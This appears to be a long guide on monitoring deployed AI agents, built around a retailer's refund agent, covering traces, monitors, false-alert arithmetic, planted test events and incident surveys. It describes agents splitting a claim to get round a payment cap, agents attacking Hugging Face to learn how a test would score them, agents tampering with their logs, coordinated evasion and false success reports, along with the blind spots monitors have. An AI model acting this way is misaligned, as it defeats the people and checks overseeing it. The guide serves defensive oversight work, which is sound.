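- A reviewer who opens the content has to give a case number, and the system logs this too.
- The system deletes content after six months, unless the run belongs to an open incident.

Keeping records for six months allows for incidents that come to light late, though the law may require a longer or shorter period. At 20 GB a month, six months of records take up about 120 GB.

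Deleting content would break a hash chain computed over the full text. The retailer can avoid this by putting only a digest of the content in the chained entry and storing the content elsewhere. When it deletes the content, the digest stays and the chain can still be verified. But anyone who suspected that a deleted text was a particular customer's name could compute the digest of that name and compare it with the stored one. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each text before computing the digest, and delete the number along with the text.

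Traces also record what employees do. If a person has to approve a refund, the trace shows who approved it and how long they took. An investigator needs the timing, because an approval after two seconds suggests that nobody read the case, but a manager could also use it to rank staff by speed. The problem is greater with an agent that assists one employee all day, because its traces amount to a transcript of her work, including questions she would not have asked her boss. If she expects her boss to read it, she may turn to shadow AI instead. The retailer should prohibit in writing any use of traces to assess employees' performance, and prevent managers from opening their own staff's traces.

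### Reasoning that developers don't release

Even a complete trace of the coffee-machine run would not show why the agent split the claim because, as Wang notes, traces in the OpenTelemetry format don't expose a model's private reasoning. The agent may have split it to get around the cap, or the model may have treated $200 as a limit on each payment and two payments as the normal way to pay a larger claim. Both cases get the same rating on the severity scale, but the fix depends on which one occurred.

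Raw reasoning can settle such questions. Wijk and colleagues had it for all of their transcripts, and concluded from it that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers. The break-in alone was consistent with either motive. If the retailer's platform provides a summary of the reasoning, the retailer should store it, but label it as the model's account.

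The retailer can also replay the run. It sends the model the same conversation up to the rejected $300 request, with simulated tools that make no real payments, and repeats this 100 times because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose the agent splits the claim in 40 of the replays. The retailer then changes the rejection message from "above the $200 cap" to "claims above $200 go to staff whole" and runs another 100. If the agent now splits the claim in only two, the old wording probably caused much of the splitting. A replay needs the full prompt, the tool results and the same model version, so the retailer can replay the October run only until January 15, when the developer switches that version off.

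## Detecting unexpected actions

The trace of the coffee-machine run shows what went wrong, but nobody at the retailer would open it unless something singled it out from the month's 100,000 runs. A monitor does this by examining an agent's activity and raising alerts. It can be a rule, a statistical test, an AI model or a person. Monitors differ mainly in what they compare a run with, such as a written limit, the agent's past behaviour or the payment ledger, and each misses problems that don't show up in its comparison.

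### Fixed rules on tool calls

The simplest monitor is a few lines of code that check each tool call, or the order of the calls, against the authorised scope. For the refund agent, rules could check that the sender is the buyer, compare refunds with the price paid, and flag any payment request that was changed after a rejection. On October 8, the last rule would have raised an alert at 14:02:21, four seconds after the agent asked for $300. These rules take almost no compute, produce the same result every time, and show the reviewer what to look for.

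A rule can only catch what somebody thought of in advance. None of these three rules would catch the 500 refunds for worn-out kettles, because each refund went to the right buyer for the right amount, and checking amounts doesn't show whose kettle is in a photograph. Rules also flag harmless cases, such as a customer who ordered with her work email address and complains from her private one. They also go out of date: when the refund cap rises to $300 in November, a rule that still uses the old figure will flag every refund between $200 and $300 until somebody changes it.

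### Comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

A statistical monitor counts something across many runs and raises an alert when the count is unusual. Suppose the agent pays 70% of about 3,300 claims a day. By chance alone, the daily share would stay within about 1.6 percentage points of 70% on 19 days out of 20. If a new model version accepted more doubtful photographs and the share jumped to 80%, the monitor would detect the change on the first day. It would also detect the refunds for the worn-out kettles. If the agent normally refunds 100 kettles a week, a week with 600 would trigger an alert, even if no single refund looked unusual.

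This method rarely detects isolated errors. Fifty wrong payments in a month change the share of claims paid by 0.05 of a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from noise. An alert also shows only that something has changed, which may not be an error. For example, a product recall would correctly lead to more kettle refunds.

Normal behaviour is also hard to define for an agent. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the same request can lead to different but equally acceptable results, so an unusual route through a task is weak evidence of a fault. The refund agent's runs are short and similar, so their normal behaviour is easier to define. But an agent that takes 40 steps to fix software may rarely take the same route twice, and a monitor that flagged every new route would flag most of its work.

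If the retailer compares each week only with the week before, the share of claims paid could rise by half a percentage point a week without looking unusual, and after 20 weeks it would be ten points higher. The retailer should therefore also compare each week with a fixed reference period that people have checked, and allow for seasonal changes.

### AI models that read traces

A second AI model can read the trace of each run alongside the scope document and check, for example, whether the agent broke a rule or did anything the retailer would want to know about. This is the only automated method here that can judge the meaning of a text. It could flag the email that tells a customer to boil a damaged kettle, or a complaint about a kettle that ends in a refund for a blender. But the model needs good instructions. Arora told The Indian Express that AI overseers rarely get clear, specific guidance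 on what to look for.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is the largest published example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months and tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own tests, and none of the highest severity. It caught every case that employees had reported, but there may be others that both the monitor and employees missed.

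Giving such a model more to read can increase false alerts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers caught over 99% of planted errors whether the traces were brief or detailed, but with more detail they wrongly rejected more of the correct work, by 21 percentage points in one arm of the experiment. Some models showed no such effect. The retailer should store full traces, but it may get fewer false alerts by showing the monitor only the parts relevant to its question.

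A model that reads traces can also be misled by errors in them. If a trace records a payment as confirmed but the money was never sent, the model can't discover this from the trace alone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors on agents that wrongly reported success. When each detector could flag 10% of the runs, the strongest AI judge found 13% of these cases and a simpler statistical detector found 72%. The paper concludes that large improvements would probably require checking the agent's actions against the state of the systems it acted on.

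### Reconciliation with business records

The nightly comparison of traces with the ledger shows whether the records are complete. To detect wrong payments, the retailer also needs records that the agent had no part in writing, such as the order database, the bank statement and the warehouse's list of returned goods. Comparing the ledger with the order database would reveal the $450 refund for a $300 coffee machine, even if the trace were lost. A payment that the card processor made twice but reported once would appear only on the bank statement.

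Reconciliation raises few false alerts, because a mismatch such as two payments for one order needs no interpretation. But it usually happens hours after the money has gone, and it covers only actions that appear in another record. The ledger won't show that the agent opened twelve other customers' orders, or that its email gave a wrong reason for a refusal. Reconciliation also won't catch a refund to a customer who dropped her own kettle, because the refund will match every record the retailer has. For some agents, such as one that summarises meetings, there may be no other record to check against.

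### People who watch and people who sample

Watching every run of the refund agent live, at about half a minute each, would take more than 800 hours a month. Even people who run only a few agents seldom watch them. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, nearly all several times a week (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely monitored the agents in real time, and most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning. One likely reason is that they assigned small tasks that the agents finished quickly.

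The developers did more of their checking afterwards and often took shortcuts. Some skimmed the output, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Several trusted the agent most when they knew little about the work, for example when the code was in an unfamiliar programming language.

The study included only 17 developers, 12 of them the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft, so it can't show how common these habits are. But the developers were experienced and were checking work in their own field. A customer-service employee who reads refund traces between other tasks is unlikely to be more thorough.

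Reading a random sample of traces is more realistic than watching the agent work. Reading 500 traces a month at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. If 500 of the month's 100,000 runs were refunds for worn-out kettles, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 50 runs contained an unexpected action, the chance would be 22%. The reviewer also has to recognise the error, which is difficult when the refund policy is unclear.

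Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors, but it can find failures that nobody predicted. The other methods mostly find the kinds of failure they were designed to detect.

### Reports from staff and customers

Firms learn about many failures from people rather than automated monitors. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. One explanation is that the AI services were immature, since nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service.

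The 38.3% is not an estimate for agents like the retailer's. Most of the incidents that the researchers studied in depth were slow services or failed installations, which ordinary monitoring can detect. Only 14.5% involved a model that ran successfully but returned bad output, which is the closest match to a wrong refund. Users often reported those incidents, so people may report more than 38.3% of an agent's wrong actions, but the study did not measure this. It also could not count incidents that nobody noticed.

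Sidhu and colleagues argue that firms may depend entirely on reports from affected people to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects. At the retailer, though, most reports about refunds will come from customers who received too little, because those who received too much have little reason to write. The retailer has to catch overpayments through reconciliation instead.

Reports can also be slow. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a deployed agent system in which people took 13 hours to 60 days to notice past failures that had raised no error. The system's automated observer runs every morning, so it could in principle catch such a failure within a day. In its first 12 days of live use, it raised no alerts, and people found no failures of the kind it covers either. A monitor may be silent because nothing went wrong or because it doesn't work, and the retailer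 can only tell which by testing it with planted events.

Because the refund agent handles complaints, a customer who writes to say that it paid the wrong person would, by default, reach the same agent. The retailer should send any second complaint about an order straight to staff and put the run number in every email so that staff can find the trace. Employees also need a simple way to report something odd without having to prove that it was an error.

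### Behaviour that monitors tend to miss

In the Indian Express interview, Arora named four kinds of behaviour that, in his professional judgement, current monitors are particularly likely to miss. He gave no detection rates, but each kind corresponds to a gap in the methods above.

The first is slow persistence, where no single attempt is dramatic enough to trigger an alert. A monitor that checks each run separately cannot add up the attempts, so the retailer should also keep running totals for each agent, such as the number of rejected requests per month. Arora's second kind is coordination between agents that is visible only across the group. He pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, where roughly 700 agents worked together although none looked suspicious individually. A firm with many agents therefore needs some checks that cover all of them together, such as which agents exchange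 messages or use the same files.

He also mentioned agents that edit their own activity logs. According to The Indian Express, roughly one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their records. A monitor should therefore read from the log store the agent can't change.

The last kind is an authorised tool used for a purpose nobody intended. The refund agent might use its email tool to promise a customer a discount on her next order. The tool call is permitted, the address is correct and no money moves, so the firm would probably discover the promise only if a person or an AI model read the email.

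### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the retailer chooses an AI monitor that seems very accurate. Its recall, the share of real unexpected actions that it catches, is 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of normal runs that it wrongly flags, is 1%. In a month with 100,000 runs, 50 contain an unexpected action:

true alerts: 50 × 90% = 45

false alerts: 99,950 × 1% ≈ 1,000

Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real unexpected action. Here it is 45 out of about 1,045, or roughly 4%. The monitor wrongly flags only 1 normal run in 100, but there are about 2,000 normal runs for every bad one, so false alerts far outnumber real ones. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 174 hours, more than one full-time job.

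Perfect recall would barely improve the monitor's precision, since only 50 of its 1,050 alerts, about 5%, would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 31%. The same pattern appears in *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluated AI models that check citations for invented references. If 2% of references were invented, only 4.0% of one model's alerts would be correct. Another model caught fewer invented references, but 9.3% of its alerts would be correct because it raised far fewer false alarms.

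A detector's precision in a test can therefore mislead a buyer whose agents fail less often than those in the test. In the test of agents that wrongly reported success, half of the statistical detector's alerts were correct. Judging by the published figures, about 7% of the runs in that test were false successes. If only 50 in 100,000 runs were false successes, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

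The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues use it for the share of alerts that turned out to be false, which was 11.0% for monitors of AI services and 3.8% for monitors of other services. The monitors of AI services therefore had a precision of 89%. If a vendor promises a false alarm rate of 1%, the retailer should ask whether that is a share of normal runs, which would mean about 1,000 false alerts a month, or a share of alerts, which would mean fewer than one.

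#### What false alerts do to reviewers

A reviewer who has to clear about 22 false alerts for every true one will probably start to expect each alert to be false. If she hurries and wrongly dismisses three in ten true alerts, the retailer catches 63% of unexpected actions instead of 90%, and the monitor's own statistics don't show the loss. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the burden on reviewers will become harder as systems grow.

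The retailer should set the monitor's threshold according to how much time its reviewers have. In 40 hours a month, they can examine 240 alerts properly, so the threshold should produce about that many, even though recall will fall. The retailer can also group alerts with the same apparent cause. If 300 alerts come from customers who use two email addresses, a reviewer can read ten of them and ask someone to fix the rule.

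### Adding a second check

A second check examines only the runs that the first one flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. About 40 true and 50 false alerts remain, so precision rises from 4% to about 45%, and the review takes 15 hours instead of 174. The second check also discards four or five true alerts, which lowers the retailer's overall recall to 81%.

That result assumes the second check's errors are unrelated to the first's. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 false alerts come from customers who write under a different surname from the one on the order. If both checks are AI models that read the same trace, the second may well make the same mistake on all 400. In that case, even if it removes 95% of the other 600, 430 false alerts remain.

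| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 174 hours |
| Second check with unrelated errors | 40 | 50 | 45% | 15 hours |
| Second check that repeats 400 of the first one's errors | 40 | 430 | 9% | 78 hours |

The best second check therefore uses different information from the first. A query to the customer database could show that both surnames belong to the same account, and would settle most of the 400 cases. Asking another AI model to reread the trace is less useful, particularly if the model comes from the same developer.

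A second check also can't recover anything that the first one missed. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found this limit in software testing, where AI models separated real bug warnings from false ones with up to 94% accuracy but could assess only the warnings that the original tool had raised. To catch more, the retailer has to run two monitors side by side and accept an alert from either. If each has 90% recall and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 99%, because each misses only a tenth of what the other misses. If they miss the same things, the retailer pays for two monitors but still catches only 90%.

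In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared pairs of monitors on attempts to get dangerous information about weapons. They paired a classifier, which is a model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, with either another classifier or a probe. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes while it writes. The errors of the classifier and the probe were more independent of each other than those of the two classifiers, and together the classifier and the probe stopped more attacks.

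### Cheap screening, costly analysis

If a second check is slow or expensive, it makes sense to run it only on suspicious cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that engineers have used this approach since at least 2001, when Viola and Jones built an image object detector that discarded most candidates with a test that took very little computation. As an example of the savings, Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while its new system adds about 1%.

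In the new system, the probe screens every conversation. It adds almost nothing to computing costs because it reuses numbers that the main model has already calculated. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a more expensive classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. An earlier two-stage version had cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single large classifier, though newer models and faster software accounted for a factor of about three of that. Replacing its first stage with the probe cut costs by a further factor of about eight.

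These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and they cover dangerous conversations rather than wrong refunds. The retailer also can't put a probe inside a model that runs on someone else's servers. But its fixed rules are nearly free too, and they can also select which traces need a careful reading. If a careful AI reading costs 5 cents per trace, reading all 100,000 would cost $5,000 a month. If rules and a small model select 5% of the traces at a cost of $100, carefully reading those costs another $250, for a total of $350.

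The first stage should flag generously, because a false alert there costs 5 cents rather than taking up ten minutes of somebody's time. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their earlier two-stage version to forward the vast majority of known attacks to the second. The retailer should also send a small random sample of the unflagged runs to the careful reader, so that it can find out what the first stage misses.

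### Alerts after the act and checks before it

A check before the agent acts can prevent a payment to the wrong person, because it holds the tool call until the check is complete. If the retailer gets an alert only after the act, it has already paid. Fixed rules and AI models can run before or after the act, but customer reports and reconciliation of completed payments can only detect problems afterwards.

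Traditionally, a person approves each of an agent's actions before it runs. People who have to approve one command after another stop paying close attention, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. For its coding agent, the company instead uses a classifier that examines actions before they run, again in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, according to the blog gu-log (2026). The system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, as besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports, and it did much worse in a separate test with deliberately ambiguous permissions. Its clear advantage over a tired person is that the share of actions it blocked stayed the same however long a session lasted, according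 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A false alarm before an action causes more trouble than one after it, because it delays a customer as well as taking up a reviewer's time. The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to each tool call, and an ordinary refund run has three calls, so a similar check on all of the agent's calls would wrongly stop about 1,200 a month. If the agent pays 70% of claims, checking only payments would wrongly stop about 280 a month.

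METR has described a check of this kind for tests of AI agents, in which an AI model reviews each proposed action and pauses the test for human review if the action looks harmful. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the check could fail if an action falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor or escapes detection, or if a human reviewer wrongly clears it. Firms that check actions beforehand therefore still need alerts afterwards. Checks made beforehand also have to be fast. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that OpenAI's monitor reviews actions after they happen, and that lower latency could eventually allow it to check them beforehand.

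Customers are used to waiting several days for a refund, so the retailer's payment code could hold each day's refunds until the next morning, after the slower checks have run. A reviewer could then stop the blender refund before any money moved. This doesn't work for looking up orders, because the agent needs the record at once to decide the claim. An alert comes too late once another customer's data is in the conversation, so the order database has to refuse requests for other customers' records.

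## Measuring incidents and the monitoring itself

By the end of October, the retailer has a month of alerts, complaints and incident records for the refund agent. Its managers want to know whether the agent is getting better or worse, and whether the monitors would detect a decline. The metrics below would help them find out (the October figures are invented).

| Metric | Formula | Refund agent, October |
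|---|---|---|
| Incident rate, at each severity level | Incidents at that level × 1,000 / runs | 17 incidents in 100,000 runs, or 0.17 per 1,000 (level 1: 0.09; level 2: 0.07; level 3: 0.01) |
| Near-miss rate | Near misses × 1,000 / runs | 6 of the 17, or 0.06 per 1,000 |
| Affected runs | Runs attached to any incident × 1,000 / runs | 524, or 5.2 per 1,000 |
| Time to detection | Time of the first alert or report − time of the first wrong action | Median 9 hours, longest 12 days |
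| Time to containment | Time from which the agent could no longer repeat the action − time of detection | Median 2 hours, longest 3 days |
| Inventory coverage | Agents in the inventory / estimated number of agents | 18 of 24, or 75% |
| Trace coverage | Runs with a full trace / runs checked | 97 of 100 |
| Source of discovery | Incidents first found by monitors, by staff or by outsiders / all incidents | Monitors 14 (82%), staff 2 (12%), customers 1 (6%) |

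The retailer opens one incident per cause, so in October the refunds for worn-out kettles count as a single incident but make up 500 of the 524 affected runs.

Detection time and containment time need separate figures because they have different remedies. Slow detection calls for better monitors, but containment may be slow only because nobody on the night shift can disable the payment key. Surveys often combine the two. In a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), reported by TechInformed, 32% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. A firm outside that 32% could be slow at either step.

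Detection times for a recent month also look shorter than they will turn out to be, because the incidents that take longest to detect haven't been counted yet. If an incident from October 30 is discovered in January, the November report can't include it. The retailer should therefore recalculate October's figures in January and again in April.

Both coverage figures depend on a list from a separate source. The estimate of 24 agents comes from the overlap between two searches and is probably too low, so the inventory probably covers at most 75% of agents. To measure trace coverage, the retailer takes 100 complaints from its mail system and looks for their traces.

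### Choosing a denominator

Suppose the retailer also has an agent that orders stock from suppliers and another that writes code for the website. The managers ask which of the three is the least reliable.

| | Refund agent | Stock agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in October | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Runs | 100,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Tool calls | 300,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of work | 833 | 333 | 1,000 |
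| Money moved | $4.2 million | $2 million | None |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 0.17 | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents per 10,000 tool calls | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Incidents per $1 million moved | 4 | 2 | Not applicable |

The coding agent has the most incidents per run, the stock agent has the most per tool call, and the refund agent has the most per hour and per dollar. All four rankings are correct. A coding run lasts two hours and includes 200 tool calls, so it has far more opportunities to go wrong than a half-minute refund.

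The right denominator depends on the decision. A manager who wants to know how likely an agent is to mishandle a customer's complaint should count runs. A security team looking for permission breaches should count tool calls, since any call could be one. An insurer would care more about the amount of money involved. For most purposes, the retailer learns more by comparing each agent with its own past than with the other two.

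Even then, the denominator can change without anyone noticing. If the platform vendor starts splitting each complaint into three runs (one to read it, one to decide and one to reply), the incident rate per run falls by two thirds although customers are no better off. Incidents per complaint would be a steadier measure for this agent.

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives and found that firms with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer agent incidents. These firms also deployed 16 times as many agents as firms that govern them manually. If both comparisons are with the same firms, those with built-in controls had about 95% fewer incidents per agent (0.75 / 16 is roughly 0.05). The controls may explain this difference, but these firms may also have smaller agents that each do less, or may overlook more of what their agents do.

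### What zero incidents can show

Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen runs and finds no incidents. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

Any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit for a clean sample is about 3 divided by its size. At that limit, the refund agent could still have 100 incidents a month.

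| Runs read, with no incident found | Reading time at two minutes each | Incidents per month that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | Up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | Up to 100 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | Up to 10 |

A firm that tries out an agent on 300 cases without a problem has learned little about rare failures. The true failure rate may well be much lower than the upper limit implied by the trial, but a trial of that size can't show that it is.

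The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident she reads. If she recognises only 70%, the 3,000 runs count as only 2,100 and the limit rises to about 143 incidents a month. The same problem affects automated monitors. A month without alerts in 100,000 runs sets a limit of three incidents only if the monitors catch every incident, so the retailer has to find out how many they miss.

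### Planted events

A planted event is a fake unexpected action that a firm feeds to its monitors to test them. Someone outside the monitoring team copies real traces and alters them, for example by changing the buyer's name. The monitors receive the altered copies with matching entries in a test version of the ledger, so no money moves and the real log stays intact. Reviewers shouldn't know which alerts come from planted events, because an event counts as caught only if the reviewer confirms that it's a problem. The retailer then removes the planted events from its incident figures.

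Suppose the retailer plants 40 events and catches 28. Its recall is therefore 70%. With only 40 events, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 82% (a 95% interval). The monitors found 14 real incidents in October, so the estimated real number is:

14 / 0.70 = 20

Uncertainty about recall alone widens this estimate to a range of 17 to 26. Staff and customers found three incidents that the monitors missed, which leaves about three that nobody found.

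An overall recall can hide a weak spot, as it does here:

| Kind of event | Planted | Caught | Real incidents found by monitors | Estimated real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong buyer | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Claim split to get round the cap | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Another customer's order opened | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Email with a promise that the policy doesn't allow | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
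| Total | 40 | 28 | 14 | 24 |

Estimating each kind separately gives 24 incidents instead of 20, and most of the extra ones are misleading emails. The estimate for emails is very uncertain because the monitors caught only two of the ten planted ones. Their recall for such emails could be anywhere from 6% to 51%, so the two real ones they found could mean there were as few as four or as many as 35. The next batch of planted events should consist mostly of emails. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many events, which is practical if software can produce the altered traces but time-consuming if a reviewer spends ten minutes on each.

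Planted events probably make monitors look better than they are, because people can only plant failures they have thought of. Copies of past incidents that customers or staff discovered are a harder test, because the monitors missed those incidents the first time. Single runs can't test a statistical monitor, so the retailer could instead add 500 kettle refunds to a test copy of one week's data and see whether the alert appears.

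### Comparing incidents before and after a change

On January 15, the refund agent moves to a new model version. The retailer recorded 10 incidents in the last 20,000 runs before the switch and records 18 in the first 20,000 after it. The 80% rise looks alarming, and someone will probably propose returning refund decisions to staff.

If the switch made no difference, each of the 28 incidents was equally likely to fall before or after it. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would then occur by chance about 18.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.185). Many statisticians would want that figure below 5% before calling the rise a real change.

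But the new version could still be worse, since the figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about a fifth in the incident rate to a fourfold rise. The agent completes 20,000 runs in six days, so the retailer can soon collect more evidence. If the same rates held over 100,000 runs of each version, there would be 50 incidents with the old version and 90 with the new one, and chance alone would produce such a gap only about once in 1,000 tries.

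Waiting introduces a different problem, because the month before January 15 includes Christmas and the month after it doesn't. If the developer offers both versions for a while, the retailer should run both in early January and assign each complaint to one of them at random. The season, the refund policy and the monitors would then be the same for both.

This test assumes that incidents are independent. It would fail badly on affected runs, because 500 kettle refunds caused by one unclear sentence are closer to one independent event than to 500. The test also assumes that the retailer decided in advance what to compare. If the retailer checks 20 metrics after every update, on average about one will cross the 5% threshold by chance, even if the update affected none of them.

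None of this should delay the response to a serious event. If the new version tells a customer to boil a damaged kettle, the retailer should stop such emails the same day, without waiting for a second case to make the statistics clearer.

### What the 2026 surveys measured

The managers may also ask how their rate of 0.17 incidents per 1,000 runs compares with other firms' rates. Several surveys published in 2026 seem to offer a benchmark. The figures below come from ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, Wprost's *„AI-Agent sprawl”*, a second survey by IBM, and Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

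| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Labs, part of Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected agent action in the past 12 months that was not intended, expected or authorised | 49.8% |
| EMA, for Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents | An agent action outside its intended scope, with or without harm | 65% |
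| Harris Poll, for Dataiku | 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries | An agent that broke business intent, policy or expectations and affected customers, finances, compliance or operations | 31% overall, 53% in the UK |
| Censuswide, for IBM | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Middle East | An AI-related incident that reached the board or top management in the past year | 80% |
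| Economist Enterprise, supported by Rubrik | More than 800 decision-makers whose organisations all run live agents | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

The shares range from 31% to 98%, largely because the surveys asked about different events. Salt Labs included suspected incidents. Dataiku's 31% covers only events that had an impact, and would rise to 79% if it included the 48% of CIOs who caught an agent's violation before it had one. The EMA figure combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable harm with the 36% who reported near misses. Without the near misses, the EMA result is almost identical to Dataiku's 31%.

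IBM's 80% covers incidents involving AI of any kind, not just agents, and includes data exposure and wrong decisions. Only 35% of the executives said they were running agents in production, so at least 45% of all respondents must have had an incident reach senior leaders without any agents in production. Market Business News also points out that the figure covers only incidents that were escalated. It would therefore include a firm that tells its board about small problems but miss one that hides large ones.

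Every share in the table is a share of respondents, so a firm with one incident in a year counts as much as a firm with 1,000. This mostly makes small firms look better. Suppose the refund agent caused only one incident per million runs. Over a year of 1.2 million runs, it would still have a 70% chance of causing at least one, and the retailer would then have to answer yes. A firm with ten such agents would almost certainly have to answer yes.

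People can also repeat a figure with the wrong denominator. EMA found measurable harm at 29% of all the firms it surveyed. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* applies the figure, as 29.2%, to just the 65% of firms that had seen an out-of-scope action, which would be 19% of all firms.

One survey did ask for a number of incidents. The full report on IBM's survey of technology executives, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026), gives an average of 54 agent incidents detected per organisation in 12 months. IBM counted any unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct. The organisations expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, so they had about 1,200. The report puts each agent at hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. At only 100 a day,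 the calculation is:

1,200 agents × 100 decisions × 365 days ≈ 44 million decisions

That makes one incident per 800,000 decisions. The firms probably detected or remembered only a small part of what went wrong, though the agents may have been that reliable. In the same survey, 70% of the executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it. IBM also measures severity differently from the retailer, classifying an incident as high severity if containment took more than four hours. A firm could therefore reduce its count of severe incidents by responding faster, even if the harm stayed the same.

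#### What the respondents could know

A "no" in these surveys can mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. Only 12.5% of the Salt Labs respondents said they could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that just 1% of respondents in the EMA survey were unsure whether an agent had acted outside its scope, although 46% could not easily produce a full record of one agent's past 30 days. Many firms that reported no out-of-scope actions may have had no good way to check.

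Respondents also claim more when the question is vague. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In the Dataiku survey, according to Decideo's *Etude Dataiku*, 90% of CIOs believed they had full visibility of all their agents, including those built outside central IT, yet 81% had no control over agents created outside approved systems. A firm can see an agent without controlling it, but it's hard to believe that many of these firms could see agents that nobody had declared.

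The small samples add further uncertainty. Even if EMA had drawn its 202 respondents at random, the 65% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The British figure is probably less certain. An earlier Dataiku survey of 600 CIOs included 75 from the UK, according to Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the 2026 survey had a similar number, the 53% could be off by 11 points. Cawley (2026) reported this result under the headline *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, but the question also covered agents that had stayed within their technical limits and merely failed to meet expectations.

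The sponsors also have something to sell. Salt Security and Cequence sell security products, and Dataiku sells tools for managing AI. Rubrik sells recovery software, and its survey concludes that firms should prepare to recover from failures. Token Security, which sells a platform for controlling agents, paid for a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and helped write the questionnaire. The surveys are still decent evidence that many large firms have seen an agent do something it shouldn't have. But the retailer can't compare its own incident rate with any of the results. A usable benchmark would need the number of incidents at each severity level, the number of runs, and some estimate of how many incidents each firm misses.

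### Rising counts and targets

Better monitoring raises the number of recorded incidents, and people can easily mistake this for a less reliable agent. Suppose that 20 incidents really happened both before and after the January switch, but the retailer improved its monitors in the same week and recall rose from 50% to 90%:

before: 20 × 50% = 10 recorded incidents

after: 20 × 90% = 18 recorded incidents

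That is the same rise as before, but the agent's behaviour has not changed. The retailer could discover this by planting events before and after the monitors changed, or by running the new monitors over the old traces.

Published trends have the same weakness. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike, in which detections of risky behaviour were growing 2.5 times as fast for agents as for people. That could be because agents are getting riskier, but firms are also running more of them and may be watching them more closely.

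Reports from staff can rise for good reasons too. If the retailer adds a simple reporting button and promises not to blame anyone, it might receive 12 reports a month instead of two. Most of the extra reports would probably be near misses and small errors that employees used to correct without telling anyone. An increase at level 1, with no change in serious incidents or in losses on the bank statement, suggests that staff are reporting a larger share of incidents. If losses rise as well, the agent is probably doing worse.

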